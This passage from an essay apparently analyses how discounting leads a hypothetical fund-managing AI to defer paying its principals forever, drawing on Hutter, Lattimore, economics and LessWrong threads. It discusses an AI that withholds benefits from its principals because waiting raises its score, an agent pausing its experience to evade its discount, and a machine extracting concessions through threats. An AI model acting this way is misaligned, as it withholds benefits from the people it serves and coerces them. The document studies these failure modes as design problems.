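The AI becomes actually inconsistent when a designer limits its search in the most obvious way, by having it look a set number of years ahead and make a new plan every year. Suppose the AI discounts at 10% over the next ten years and ignores everything after that.

At the start, the AI's best plan is to spend in year 10, for a score of 239. Year 11 is beyond its horizon and counts for nothing. A year later, year 11 is within the horizon. With $120 in the fund, spending in year 10 now scores 263 and spending in year 11 scores 286, so the AI drops its old plan. It does the same every year, so it always plans to pay its principals in ten years.

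From the outside, this AI looks like Freeman's, since neither spends, but the two would respond differently to an offer to lock in their current plan. On the first day, the AI with the moving horizon would accept being forced to spend in year 10, because no other plan scores higher by its own measure. An AI with a constant rate and no horizon would ask for a later date.

Lattimore and Hutter show that a moving horizon can cause endless deferral even when rewards hardly grow. In their example, an agent can take a reward of 1/2 now or wait one step for 2/3, two steps for 3/4, and so on, with the reward approaching 1. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An agent with exponential discounting eventually stops waiting, because the gains from waiting shrink while the discount for each step stays the same.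 At a discount rate of 10% a step, it waits two steps and takes the 3/4.

Programs that play chess and similar games often look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter observe that these programs seldom have serious trouble of this kind, and suggest that most games do not reward delay as their example does. An investment fund does reward delay, so the success of game-playing programs gives little reason to expect that an AI managing a fund would avoid the problem.

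Forecasting its own behaviour would help this AI, though it did not help the one with a constant rate. Suppose it expects that, if the fund is still unspent, it will spend in year 10, in year 21, in year 32 and so on. In year 10 the next of these dates is eleven years away, beyond its horizon, so waiting looks worthless and it spends. In each earlier year, a spending date lies within the horizon, so it waits, and the forecast comes true. Other forecasts with the same spacing also work, and under each the AI spends within ten years. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that, in their framework of limited rewards, a rational policy exists for an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent.

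### Patience without limit

An AI with no horizon and no discounting, which simply maximises its average reward over its whole life, can also defer forever. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) considers an agent that gets a single reward when it first switches from one action to another. The reward is (k − 1)/k if it switches in step k, so it approaches 1 the longer the agent waits. An agent that will live for m steps should switch in step m. The longer its life, the later it should switch, and an agent with an infinite life never does. Hutter sums this up as "Immortal agents are lazy". The agent ends up with zero although it could have had almost 1.

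In this example any constant discount rate above zero would make the agent switch. Hutter measures how far ahead such an agent looks by its *effective horizon*, the time after which only half of the total weight remains. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this is a little over seven years. The effective horizon depends only on the weights, so a short one does not rule out waiting for fifty years. Hutter's rewards have an upper limit, but in Freeman's example the payoff grows faster than the weight falls, so most of what the AI can gain always lies beyond its effective horizon.

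### Consistent discounting at a changing rate

Strotz's result does not rule out consistent agents whose discount rate changes, because it covers only rules in which weights depend only on delay. Under those rules, an agent is consistent only if its discount rate is constant. Today the agent compares years 1 and 2 using its weights for delays of one and two years. In year 1 it compares them using its weights for delays of zero and one year. The two comparisons agree for every possible pair of rewards only if the ratio between the weights is the same in both. Repeating the argument for later years shows that each weight must be the same fraction of the one before it, which is exponential discounting.

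Lattimore and Hutter also let the weights depend on the agent's age. They prove that an agent is consistent exactly when, at any age, its weights on future dates are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those dates at the start. It can scale all the weights together, but it can't change their relative sizes. An agent with a fixed final date meets this condition, but one with a moving horizon doesn't, because its weight on year 11 starts at zero and later becomes positive, and no multiple of zero is positive.

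Small departures from consistency do little harm in their framework. The loss, judged by the agent's initial preferences, is limited by how much the weights change over time, so rounding errors in an exponential rule cannot cause anything like endless deferral. This limit does not rule out endless deferral with a moving horizon, because each step gives full weight to a date that previously had none.

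Researchers have since tried consistent alternatives in learning systems. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) implements Lattimore and Hutter's more general discounting in a working agent. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues that a single discount factor is often too restrictive and reports that its time-consistent method did better than an earlier inconsistent one.

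Hutter's example of a consistent alternative gives step k of the agent's life a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). The effective horizon equals the agent's age, so a ten-year-old agent gives half of its total weight to the next ten years, and a fifty-year-old agent gives half to the next fifty. He finds this appealing because nobody has to choose a timescale in advance, and because people perhaps plan in a similar way.

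With Freeman's fund, such an AI would never contradict itself, but it would never pay out either. In its first year, it would rather spend then than in any of years 2 to 36. But year 37 scores slightly higher than year 1, and the score keeps rising every year after that. As the AI gets older, it discounts each further year less, so its gain from waiting one more year rises towards the full 20%.

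## What would bring the waiting to an end?

Freeman expected his AI to wait "until circumstances change". An AI with linear utility would stop waiting when its return became too low to make up for discounting. Growth could slow, the AI could run out of room to expand, the fund could become too risky to hold, or the AI could grow so large that it depresses its own return. Some of these changes would end the wait within a lifetime, but others might come only after the principals had died.

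### Slowing growth

Suppose the AI's return starts at 20% and falls by 2% of its current value each year, while its discount rate stays at 10%. With continuous compounding, the return after t years is 0.20 × e^(−0.02t).

1. While the return is above 10%, every further year of saving raises the AI's score, so it waits.
2. The return reaches 10% when e^(−0.02t) equals one half, after about 34.7 years.
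3. The returns over those years add up to 10 × (1 − ½) = 5, so the fund has grown by a factor of e^5, or about 148.
4. Discounting takes 0.10 × 34.7 = 3.47 off the exponent. The fund's discounted value is therefore e^1.53, or about 4.6 times what it was at the start.

At that point the AI spends everything. If it kept waiting, it would lose part of the gain each year, and after about year 80 it would have done better to spend on the first day.

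A more patient AI would wait much longer under the same conditions.

| Discount rate | Year in which the AI spends | Growth of the fund by then | Growth of its discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14 | 12-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 10% | 35 | 148-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 5% | 69 | 1,800-fold | 57-fold |
| 1% | 150 | 13,400-fold | 3,000-fold |

For a falling return to end the waiting, it has to drop below the discount rate and stay there. If an AI with a 10% discount rate foresees three years of 5% returns followed by a recovery to 20%, it will wait, because a year and a half at 20% makes up for the three years at 5%. If the return levels off at 11%, the AI never spends, because the return still exceeds the discount rate.

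In the 10% case, a principal who was forty at the start is seventy-five when the money arrives, and one who was sixty is probably dead. An AI with a single principal would take this into account, since it can't help a dead person. But if it serves many people and a dollar does as much good for one as for another, a death doesn't reduce the good the money can do as long as enough others remain to use it. Whether present people should go without for the sake of later ones is an ethical question that the arithmetic doesn't settle.

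### Running out of room

Physical resources can't keep growing at 20% a year for long. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) estimate the total mass of a large supercluster of galaxies at about 3 × 10^47 kilograms. A project that started with one kilogram and grew by 20% each year would need the mass of the Earth after about 313 years and the mass of the supercluster after about 600, but light takes more than 300 million years to cross a supercluster of that size.

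An AI that expands at a fixed speed in all directions reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time. After t years, the volume is growing at a rate of 3/t a year, which is 30% in year 10, 3% in year 100 and 0.3% in year 1,000. This rate falls to the discount rate ρ when t = 3/ρ. If the AI's resources grew in this way, it would wait until year 30 to spend them with a discount rate of 10%, and until year 300 with a rate of 1%.

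Phil Goetz worked through a similar case in *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, posted in May 2011 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He imagined a civilization that spreads at the speed of light from the centre of a flat galaxy with 100 billion stars. Its utility each year is proportional to the number of stars it holds, which at first grows roughly with the square of time. He based his discount rate on investment returns that double money every ten years, so utility counts half as much for each decade it is delayed. He calculated that about 97% of all the value would arrive in the first ten years, and concluded that such an agent would hardly care about anything later, including the extinction of all life.

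A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly did the same calculation and got the reverse: 3% in the first ten years and 97% afterwards. The commenter was right. Goetz had evaluated his formula at year 10 and mistaken the value of everything after the first ten years for the value of those ten years. With the corrected formula, half of the value arrives by about year 39 and 99% by about year 121. A weaker version of his argument still holds, since very little after the first century or so counts. He found that alarming, but it is good news for the principals of an AI that keeps saving, because the AI eventually loses its reason to save.

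Another commenter, Manfred, pointed out that the argument assumes a limit to how much utility fits in each unit of space. Without that limit, utility could grow faster than the volume of space the civilization reaches. Manfred thought the assumption reasonable because there is a limit to how much information fits in each unit of space. Goetz accepted that the future would matter if growing knowledge could keep raising the utility from each star exponentially.

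Paul Christiano, also replying to Goetz, asked how confident anyone could be in the physics. Someone who is 99% sure that nothing can outrun light should still give some weight to the remaining 1%. Suppose an AI with linear utility sees a 1% chance that 20% growth will continue forever and assumes that the fund will otherwise be worthless. At a 10% discount rate, waiting more than about 46 years has a higher expected value than spending today. A fall in returns would not reliably end the waiting unless the AI ruled out a permanent recovery, because the same calculation favors waiting if a recovery has any probability at all.

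Carl Shulman raised the same possibility in the thread, mentioning new universes as one way growth might go on indefinitely. He added that there was a limit to how much it motivated him, because his concern for distant strangers is bounded. A linear utility function has no such bound.

Shulman also noticed that an agent that discounts by the time it experiences could avoid the discount. It could put itself into storage while others carried out the expansion, and wake up when the resources were ready. It would have experienced no time in storage, so the delay would not reduce the value it placed on those resources. A designer who relies on discounting to end the wait should therefore make the agent discount by calendar time.

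The discount rate must also stay fixed when growth slows. Goetz had set his to match market returns, and a commenter called roystgnr asked why it should remain fixed if those returns changed. If a designer reset the AI's discount rate each year to the current return, the rate would fall along with returns, so waiting would never be worse than spending and the AI would have no reason to stop waiting.

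### The danger of losing everything

A yearly chance h of losing the whole fund, which economists call a hazard rate, works like adding h to the discount rate ρ. The AI should then wait only when the growth rate r is above ρ + h, so a large enough risk makes it spend at once.

A smaller risk leaves the principals worse off than a large one. If the AI has a 5% chance each year of losing everything, the fund's expected discounted value still rises by about 3.6% with each year of waiting, so the AI waits. After a century, a $100 fund has an expected discounted value of about $3,560 but only a 0.6% chance of still existing. Because the AI chooses to wait every year, it is practically certain to lose the money before it pays anyone.

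A single dangerous year wouldn't make the AI spend either. If it faced a 30% chance of losing everything next year and no danger afterwards, a little over four years of growth would make up for the expected loss.

A principal's death affects the discount rate differently from human extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare the two in a model where each person has a constant yearly risk m of dying and humanity has a constant yearly risk M of extinction. A selfish person weights utility t years away by (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t, so for small risks their discount rate is about m + M. For a family line or a population in which births replace deaths, the rate depends only on M. With m at 1% and M at 0.1%, an AI that serves one person should add about 1.1 percentage points to its discount rate, but one that serves a stable population should add only 0.1. An AI that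 adds up utility over a growing population should also subtract the population's growth rate.

Evidence collected by Chow and colleagues suggests that people's risk of death affects how much they save and invest in education. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies concern individual deaths, and Chow and colleagues found almost no evidence on how extinction risk affects saving.

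Growiec and Prettner conclude from their model that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. An AI that is already waiting has the opposite incentive as long as the total risk stays below the threshold, because each percentage point it takes off the hazard rate makes waiting more profitable. It would pay for guards, backups and legal protection, all of which prolong the wait. If the risk started at 5% a year and halved every decade, the fund would have about a 49% chance of lasting for ever. Sandberg and colleagues cite a similar result that a machine system which keeps adding backup copies, even quite slowly, can have a positive chance of surviving indefinitely.

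### The AI's own weight

A fund that grows faster than the rest of the economy can't remain a small part of it. If it starts with a millionth as much capital as everyone else and grows by 20% a year while theirs grows by 3%, it catches up in about 90 years. Well before then, the AI may have trouble finding investments that still pay 20%. The more machines each worker already has, the less another one adds to output, so returns fall as capital accumulates.

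In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if some people were more patient than others, society would split into two classes, with the thrifty owning all the wealth and everyone else living at subsistence level. In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of this for households that differ in their discount rates and can't borrow against future wages. As long as the return on capital is above the lowest discount rate, the most patient household keeps saving, which pushes the return down. The other households run down their savings once the return falls below their own discount rates. In the long run the most patient household owns all the capital, the others live on their wages, and the return equals the owner's discount rate.

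If Freeman's AI had a discount rate of 10%, it would be much less patient than the people in Chow and colleagues' calculation, who discount at 1%. In Becker's economy, their saving would drive the return down towards 1%. Once the return fell below 10%, the AI would spend its fund. An AI with a rate of 0.1% would be more patient than they are and would come to own everything. Once the return had fallen to 0.1%, the AI would have no reason to add to its capital and could at last pay out the income.

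Becker's model is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, its economy doesn't grow in the long run. In a growing economy, the Ramsey rule keeps the return on capital above ordinary savers' discount rate, so their saving might not bring the return down to the AI's discount rate. Second, the model relies on workers being scarce. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers AI that could outperform people in all economically valuable tasks and automate labour completely. If the AI could buy automated workers as easily as machines, the return might hardly fall as the AI accumulated capital.

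### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues describe the longest wait in this literature. To explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, they suggest that early ones may be aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season as some animals do. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the temperature of the surroundings. Because the universe is cooling, a civilization that wants to maximize computation could store its energy now and get up to 10^30 times as much computation from it later. In theory, the mass-energy of the Earth would then power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

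The gain grows exponentially with time, just as Freeman's fund does, and the paper calls this problem the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". A lower limit on temperature resolves it. After about 1.4 trillion years, the background radiation will be colder than the faint radiation that an expanding universe always produces, and further waiting will gain nothing. A civilization might reasonably start earlier, after about 270 billion years, when further cooling no longer reduces errors in its computers. Starting on a small scale before then would waste energy, because most of the gain comes near the end of the wait.

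A gain of a factor of 10^30 over 1.4 trillion years is a return of only about 0.000000005% a year. Any higher constant discount rate on calendar time, or any higher yearly risk of losing the stored energy, would make the full wait a bad choice. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a mature civilization would have removed most dangers and could pause its own experience, so that the wait would feel like an instant, as in Shulman's loophole.

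Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object to the physics of this argument in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They point out that a civilization can run an engine between a hot object and a cold one and put the disorder from its computers into the cold one, instead of releasing it into the background radiation. The number of bits it can erase in this way depends on how far its matter is from a uniform temperature, not on the background temperature. It can therefore compute now without giving anything up later, until it controls all the matter within reach and has brought it to one temperature. Only then would it gain by waiting for the universe to cool.

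The disagreement is about how much a civilization gains by waiting. If Bennett and colleagues are right, it currently gains nothing by sleeping. They had to build their own model of the original argument because the first paper didn't provide one, and they acknowledge that a more realistic treatment of the radiation might undermine both sides. For an AI that serves people, a mistake of this kind would be very harmful, since those people could go without benefits for billions of years for a gain that didn't exist.

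### What growth and interest rates suggest

Real returns on safe assets have been far below the 20% in Freeman's example. Chow and colleagues report that the 30-year real interest rate in the United States averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. An AI that discounted at 10% and could earn only 1.6% would spend its fund at once, and the interest rate would have to rise more than sixfold to change that. Shares and private businesses usually return more than government bonds, but with more risk.

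An AI that discounted at 1% a year would wait even if growth were 1.6% a year, although waiting fifty years would raise its discounted utility by only about 35%.

AI itself might bring much higher returns, since by the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, faster expected growth raises interest rates. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth over the following decade. Based on a straight line fitted to the data, a US rate of 1.6% corresponds to forecast growth of 2.6% a year, and a British rate of −0.2% to 0.7%. They warn that the observations overlap and that they ran no formal statistical tests. The data also include no growth rates near 20% a year, let alone the 30% they use to represent explosive growth.

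They concluded that investors in 2022 either did not expect advanced AI to transform the economy within 30 to 50 years or were badly mistaken. Market prices from 2022 are too old to show what investors expect now. Low interest rates are also ambiguous evidence about growth. If growth brings new things worth buying, such as extra decades of healthy life, extra money may remain more useful to people as they get richer, and rates would then rise less than the usual calculation implies.

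High interest rates would be ambiguous too. Chow and colleagues note that fear of extinction should also raise them, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. The part of the return that reflects this fear gives the AI no reason to wait, since the same danger adds to its hazard rate. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks when society should continue with AI that may raise growth but may also cause human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* covers outcomes from unprecedented abundance to extinction and treats their probabilities as highly uncertain. An AI deciding whether to wait would have to estimate the growth and the danger together.

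An AI with linear utility may wait even when current returns are low, because a boom might come. Suppose it discounts at 10% a year and earns 2% a year for ten years, after which an AI-driven boom may begin. If the boom comes, the fund earns 30% a year for twenty years, and waiting until it ends yields about 25 times the discounted value of spending at the start. If the boom does not come, the AI can spend in year ten and still get 45% of that starting value. It should therefore wait if it thinks the boom has more than about a 2.3% chance of happening.

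## Would adopting the principals' discount rate cure it?

A designer who doesn't want to rely on slowing growth to end the deferral can change how the AI values the future. Freeman closes by hinting that the AI might guess how to discount while it guesses people's utilities. He may have been thinking more about his trouble with bounding the search than about endless deferral, but his idea suggests a natural remedy for deferral, which is to have the AI discount as its principals do.

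### The case for a shared rate

A participant in a later forum discussion argued that a machine has to discount human welfare at the same rate as humans do, because otherwise it could make threats that it would lose little by carrying out. If people discount at 10% a year and a machine at 1%, a ten-year delay cuts a benefit's value by about 61% at the people's rate but by less than 10% at the machine's, so the machine could demand concessions for delivering on time. A machine that discounted much faster than people do could threaten them with a terrible future, since it would give that future little weight.

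The same participant wanted the machine to have two discount rates, with a much higher one for its own rewards, such as praise, than for human welfare. Otherwise it might sacrifice people's welfare now as part of a long plan to earn praise later.

The argument about threats applies only to an AI whose utility depends on getting something from people besides their welfare. The AI in Freeman's example has no such goal, so it has no reason to bargain. It delays benefits because delay raises its utility. A simpler argument supports the remedy for this kind of AI. If it ranks every possible schedule of benefits exactly as its principals do, it prefers a later schedule only when they do too, so they may wait a long time but no longer than they would have chosen to.

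Another participant replied that such a machine needs no discounting of its own. If its goal is for people to get whatever they want for themselves, it will deliver benefits on the schedule they prefer, and its behavior will reflect their discounting.

A machine with its principals' discount rate built into its utility function at first makes the same choices as one that follows their current wishes, but the two can diverge later. Suppose the built-in rate is 10% and the principals come to discount at 4%, perhaps because medicine has lengthened their lives. The first machine would judge adopting the new rate to be a mistake, because it would then save money that it now prefers to spend. The second would follow the change. The participant who wanted a shared rate agreed, and expected an AI that modelled itself on people to change its discounting as lifespans changed and as people were born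 and died.

Even with only one principal, the designer also has to decide how to weigh the wishes that person has at different times. Suppose the machine gives equal weight to the principal's wishes in every year and does no discounting itself. The principal in year 10 cares fully about utility in year 10, and the same person in each earlier year cares about it at a discount. At a 10% rate these weights add up to about 7.1, compared with 1 for utility at the start, and for later years the total approaches 11. The machine would therefore give the future more weight than its principal ever does, and it would have no best plan even with logarithmic utility.

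This problem disappears if the machine acts each year only on the principal's current wishes. As long as the principal's discount rate stays constant, those wishes agree with the plan from the year before.

### Copying the rate alone

Suppose the fund earns 20% a year, compounded continuously. The principal discounts at 10%, has logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1) and lives on the fund alone. By the formula for the saving problem, the principal therefore wants the AI to spend 10% of the fund each year.

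An AI that copies the 10% rate but has linear utility spends nothing. If the designer raises the rate to 25%, the AI spends the whole fund on the first day. That would be harmless if the AI handed over cash that the principal could invest at the same return. But if it bought food and medical care for immediate use, the principal would have nothing to live on afterwards.

No intermediate discount rate gives the right result, because the AI saves everything at rates below 20% and spends everything at rates above it. At exactly 20%, it is indifferent between all schedules that use up the fund.

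A wrong discount rate does much less damage if the curvature of the AI's utility function is right. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 5%, the AI spends 5% of the fund a year, half as much as the principal wants. The principal still loses the equivalent of about 18% of the fund.

If the AI's utility has some curvature but not the right amount, the designer can compensate by adjusting its discount rate. At a return of 20%, the formula gives spending of 10% a year if the AI's discount rate is 20% minus 10% times its curvature. The table shows how an AI adjusted this way behaves when the return changes.

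| AI's curvature (σ) | Discount rate that gives 10% spending at a 20% return | Yearly spending if the return falls to 5% | Yearly spending if the return rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 25% | no optimal plan |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 15% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.5% | 15% |

The principal, who has logarithmic utility, wants 10% in every case, and only the AI with the same curvature keeps to this. The AI with a curvature of 0.5 would look well behaved while the return stayed at 20%. If a boom then raised the return to 30%, this AI would no longer have a best plan, and endless deferral could begin after years of regular payments. A designer who tested it only at ordinary returns would miss the fault.

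The AI therefore has to copy the principal's whole preference over time, including the discount rate, the curvature of the utility function, and the resources the principal would have at each date without the AI's help.

### A faithful copy may still wait for decades

Other income can make a long wait attractive to the principal too. Suppose a person with the same preferences earns $30,000 a year, expects no raise, and has $100 in a fund that grows at 20%. If they leave the fund alone, its discounted value grows by about 10% a year, and for a long time it is too small relative to their income for diminishing returns to matter.

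The date of the first withdrawal follows from the saving problem.

1. Once this person starts to draw on the fund, they want their consumption to grow by 10% a year, the difference between the return and their discount rate.
2. At a 20% return, the present value of consumption that starts at $30,000 and grows at 10% for ever is ten times $30,000.
3. Their constant income has a present value of five times $30,000, so the fund has to cover the other five, which is $150,000.
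4. A $100 fund reaches $150,000 after nearly 37 years.

An AI that copied this person's preferences perfectly would pay nothing for almost 37 years, and the person would agree with it throughout. If the fund held $150,000 at the start, payments would begin immediately.

The calculation assumes the person has no known date of death to plan around, but having one would change the answer less than one might expect. Someone who is forty now and knows they will die at eighty-five should start drawing on the fund at about seventy-three, when it holds roughly $73,000, and use it up over the remaining twelve years.

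So fully adopting the principal's discount rate prevents delays that the principal would reject, but doesn't guarantee that benefits will come early. Whether people's impatience deserves this much deference is an ethical question. With several principals, the AI also needs a way to choose between one person's benefit now and another's later, and copying each person's preferences doesn't provide one.

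### The trap in money discount rates

The discount rates that a designer can most easily observe are for money. Someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $115 in a year has a money discount rate of about 15%. This isn't the ρ in the AI's utility function, because it also includes any fall the person expects in the value of an extra dollar. By the Ramsey rule, the money discount rate is ρ + σg, where g is the person's expected consumption growth.

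Two people can have the same 15% discount rate for different reasons. One has linear utility and a ρ of 15%. The other has a ρ of 3% and a curvature of 2, and expects their consumption to grow by 6% a year, which adds 12 points. If each had to live entirely on a fund that earns 20%, the first person would want the AI to keep saving, because the return exceeds 15%. The second would want it to spend 11.5% of the fund a year from the start.

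Small choices do not reveal the difference. Both people would pass up a dollar today for the same dollar after a year's growth at 20%, because their money discount rate is below the return. They disagree only when the sum is large enough to change how they live. For a fund that is small beside the principals' other income, the money discount rate is the right rate to compare with the return. The mistake is to apply it to a large fund, or to a time when people expect different growth. If both came to expect no growth, the first person's money discount rate would stay at 15% and the second's would drop to 3%.

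A designer who has the right curvature can still go wrong by counting growth twice. Suppose the AI serves the second person, with a curvature of 2, but the designer enters the money rate of 15% as ρ. The AI then spends 17.5% of the fund in the first year instead of 11.5%. It spends more than the person wants for about seven years and less after that. By year 30, it pays out only about a quarter of what the right plan would.

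With linear utility, the same mistake can hide endless deferral. If ρ should be 3% but the designer enters a money rate of 25%, the AI spends everything at once, although with the correct ρ it would have waited.

People's choices about money reflect growth, but a commenter under *Against discount rates* pointed out that they also reflect the risk of not being paid. Someone offered a dollar now or $1.10 in a year can be almost certain of getting the dollar, but has many reasons to doubt that the $1.10 will arrive. A person who takes the dollar may therefore be quite patient but cautious about the offer.

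The AI should keep only the parts of a person's discount rate that reflect pure time preference or risks that still apply when the AI is paying. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility discounts at 10%, with 2 percentage points for pure time preference, 3 for the chance of dying before being paid and 5 for doubts about the payer. An AI that is certain to pay should drop the 5 points for doubts about the payer, but keep the 3 for death because the person could still die first. It should therefore spend 5% of the fund a year. If it treated the whole 10% as pure time preference and then allowed for death separately, it would count the risk of death twice and spend 13% a year.

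The forum participant who compared the machine to a mirror argued that most impatience in living things arises because they may die, grow weaker with age, and have little ability to predict or control distant events. A capable machine can predict and control more, so a discount rate taken from people may include allowances for limits that it doesn't have. The participant concluded that designers should state which outcomes they want and leave the machine to work out the allowances. This would avoid counting the same risk twice, but it would not specify how much impatience remains without the allowances, and an AI with a fund that earns 20% needs that number.

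### Contracts between parties with different rates

Economists have studied a similar mismatch in contract theory. In 2006 Peter DeMarzo and Yuliy Sannikov analysed a firm whose investors can't observe its cash flow and whose manager can pocket some of it. To keep him honest, the investors promise him pay in the future. They raise the promise when he reports good results and cut it when he reports bad ones. If the promise falls too low, they close the firm, even though it may still be worth running. A larger promise makes closure less likely, so the investors have a reason to let the promise grow instead of paying him.

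In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, the investors eventually pay the manager because he discounts the future faster than they do. If he discounts at 10% and they discount at 5%, they can postpone a $100 payment by a year without making him worse off only by raising it to $110, which costs them about $104.80 in present value. Once the promise is large enough, this extra cost outweighs the benefit of protecting the firm, and they pay him in cash.

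If both sides discounted at 5%, postponing the payment would cost the investors nothing and would still protect the firm, so they would do better to wait however large the promise had become. But a promise they never keep is worthless to the manager. The model therefore has no best contract in this case, since a contract that starts paying later is always better. If the manager discounted at 3%, each year of delay would save the investors almost 2% of the cost, so they would have even more reason to wait.

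Economists call the manager the agent, but his position resembles that of the AI's principals because he is waiting for money that somebody else controls. In this model, the waiting ends only because the two sides have different discount rates, so giving them the same rate would make it endless. The comparison is imperfect because the investors want to keep the money for themselves and the AI does not. But the manager's utility is linear in money, as in Freeman's example, and that matters more than the match between the rates. In Sannikov's 2008 model, an employer and a worker discount at the same rate, but the worker values each extra dollar less than the last. He therefore gets less from one enormous payment in the distant future than from regular pay, and once the promise is large enough, the employer pays him while he works.

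## Can a machine learn how its principals discount?

Few people could state their discount rate, the curvature of their utility, or whether they discount every year of delay equally. An AI that copies their preferences would therefore have to infer them, as Freeman suggested. Economists and psychologists have spent decades trying to measure discounting, with very mixed results.

### What people choose when asked

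Researchers usually estimate a person's discount rate by finding two rewards at different dates that the person values equally, then calculating the rate this implies. Purchases can also reveal a rate. If a buyer is indifferent between a cheap appliance and one that costs $100 more but saves $20 of electricity a year for ten years, the implied rate is 15.1% a year. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) gives this example and collects the results of 42 studies published from 1978 onwards. The implied yearly rates run from −6% to infinity, and the range did not narrow over time. The table shows results from six of the studies.

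| What people chose between | Delay | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of money | 3 to 29 days | 3,678% to infinity |
| Sums of money | 3 months to 10 years | 7% to 345% |
| Sums of money | 1 to 37 months | 28% |
| Amounts of rice | 7 months to 2 years | 26% to 69% |
| States of health | 2 to 15 years | 6% to 9% |
| Years of life | 6 to 57 years | 0% to 3% |

An AI with linear utility and a 20% return would only need to know whether its principals' rate is above or below 20%. Of the 42 studies, twelve put the rate entirely below 20%, twelve put it entirely above, and eighteen have results on both sides. Eleven of the twelve low results concern health or years of life, while all of the high ones concern money, coupons or food. An AI that pays for medical care might therefore need a different rate from one that hands out cash. But the health studies also tend to cover longer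 delays, which may explain the difference instead.

Frederick and colleagues give several reasons why such figures are poor measures of impatience. Many of them, like other discount rates for money, also reflect the curvature of utility and doubts about being paid. A 1996 study measured the curvature separately and found discount rates for utility well below those for dollars. Borrowing and saving also complicate the figures. Someone who can earn 4% at a bank has no financial reason to prefer $100 today to $150 in a year, yet people with thousands of dollars in savings make choices like this. Frederick and colleagues attribute the disagreement among estimates partly to differences in method and partly to the assumption that a single rate governs all of a person's choices. If that assumption is false, there is no single rate for the AI to learn.

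In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) used one method to survey 13,629 people in 61 countries about hypothetical sums. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and amounts elsewhere were scaled to local incomes. People who chose the $500 were then offered $600 and then $750 for waiting. Those who chose to wait were offered $510 and then $505. The questions sort people into broad bands, so a person who turns down $750 has a money discount rate above 50%, but it could be 60% or 600%.

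Country averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, on a scale from 0 (most patient) to 19 (least patient). Differences between countries accounted for at most 20% of the variation in scores, so a national average is a poor guide to any one principal's patience. People in countries with high inflation tended to have a strong preference for money now. An AI would be wrong to read this preference as pure impatience, because people have good reason not to wait for money that is losing value.

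The survey also tested whether people's choices fit a constant rate. Some people take $500 now over $550 in a year but would wait from year one to year two for the same extra $50, a reversal that hyperbolic discounting predicts. Others are more patient with $5,000 than with $500, which matters for a fund that grows from a small sum to a large one. The most common departure, found in 40.1% of participants, involved losses. These people prefer a smaller gain now to a larger one later, but they would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. Someone who discounts at more than 10% a year should prefer to pay later.

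54% of participants showed at least one such departure. The rest may not discount at a constant rate either, because someone who always takes the earlier money cannot show a reversal.

*Universal time preference* combines several international data sets into one measure of patience for each country, which correlates at 0.89 with one existing survey across 76 countries. The measure helps rank countries by how patient their people tend to be, but an AI would still need to convert a country's score into a yearly discount rate on utility.

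### Inferring goals from behaviour

An AI could instead watch what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and the machine learns how to act. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the method together with a branch of economics that developed similar mathematics independently. Both describe a person's situation by four things:

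- the states the person can be in and the actions available in each;
- the reward for each action in each state;
- the probability that an action leads from one state to another;
- the discount factor, which is the weight on a reward one step later, or 1/(1 + ρ).

The person's choices depend on all four. The standard model treats these choices as partly random. The person usually picks the action with the highest value, but picks others more often when the values are close. The learner tries different rewards until the predicted behaviour matches the record.

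This can work on a large scale. Researchers applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the inferred preferences improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But that system's users make much the same kind of trip as those in the data, and a trip usually ends within hours. An AI with a fast-growing fund would have to predict what people want over decades, in circumstances they have never faced.

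Economists infer people's preferences from their behaviour to predict what they would do under different policies. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that economists could not tell from past changes in the tax what a large cut would do. Instead, they estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and used the estimates to predict their behaviour under other taxes. Such predictions depend on finding people's actual preferences, but different preferences can produce the same behaviour.

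### Two people who act alike

Suppose Anna discounts utility at 50% a year and Ben at 5%. Each has to choose between a concert tonight and a trip next year. The concert is worth 10 units of utility to both. The trip is worth 18 to Anna and 12.6 to Ben when it takes place.

| Option | Value to Anna today | Value to Ben today |
|---|---|---|
| Concert tonight | 10 | 10 |
| Trip in one year | 12 | 12 |
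| Same trip in two years | 8 | 11.4 |
| Trip in two years, 20% better | 9.6 | 13.7 |

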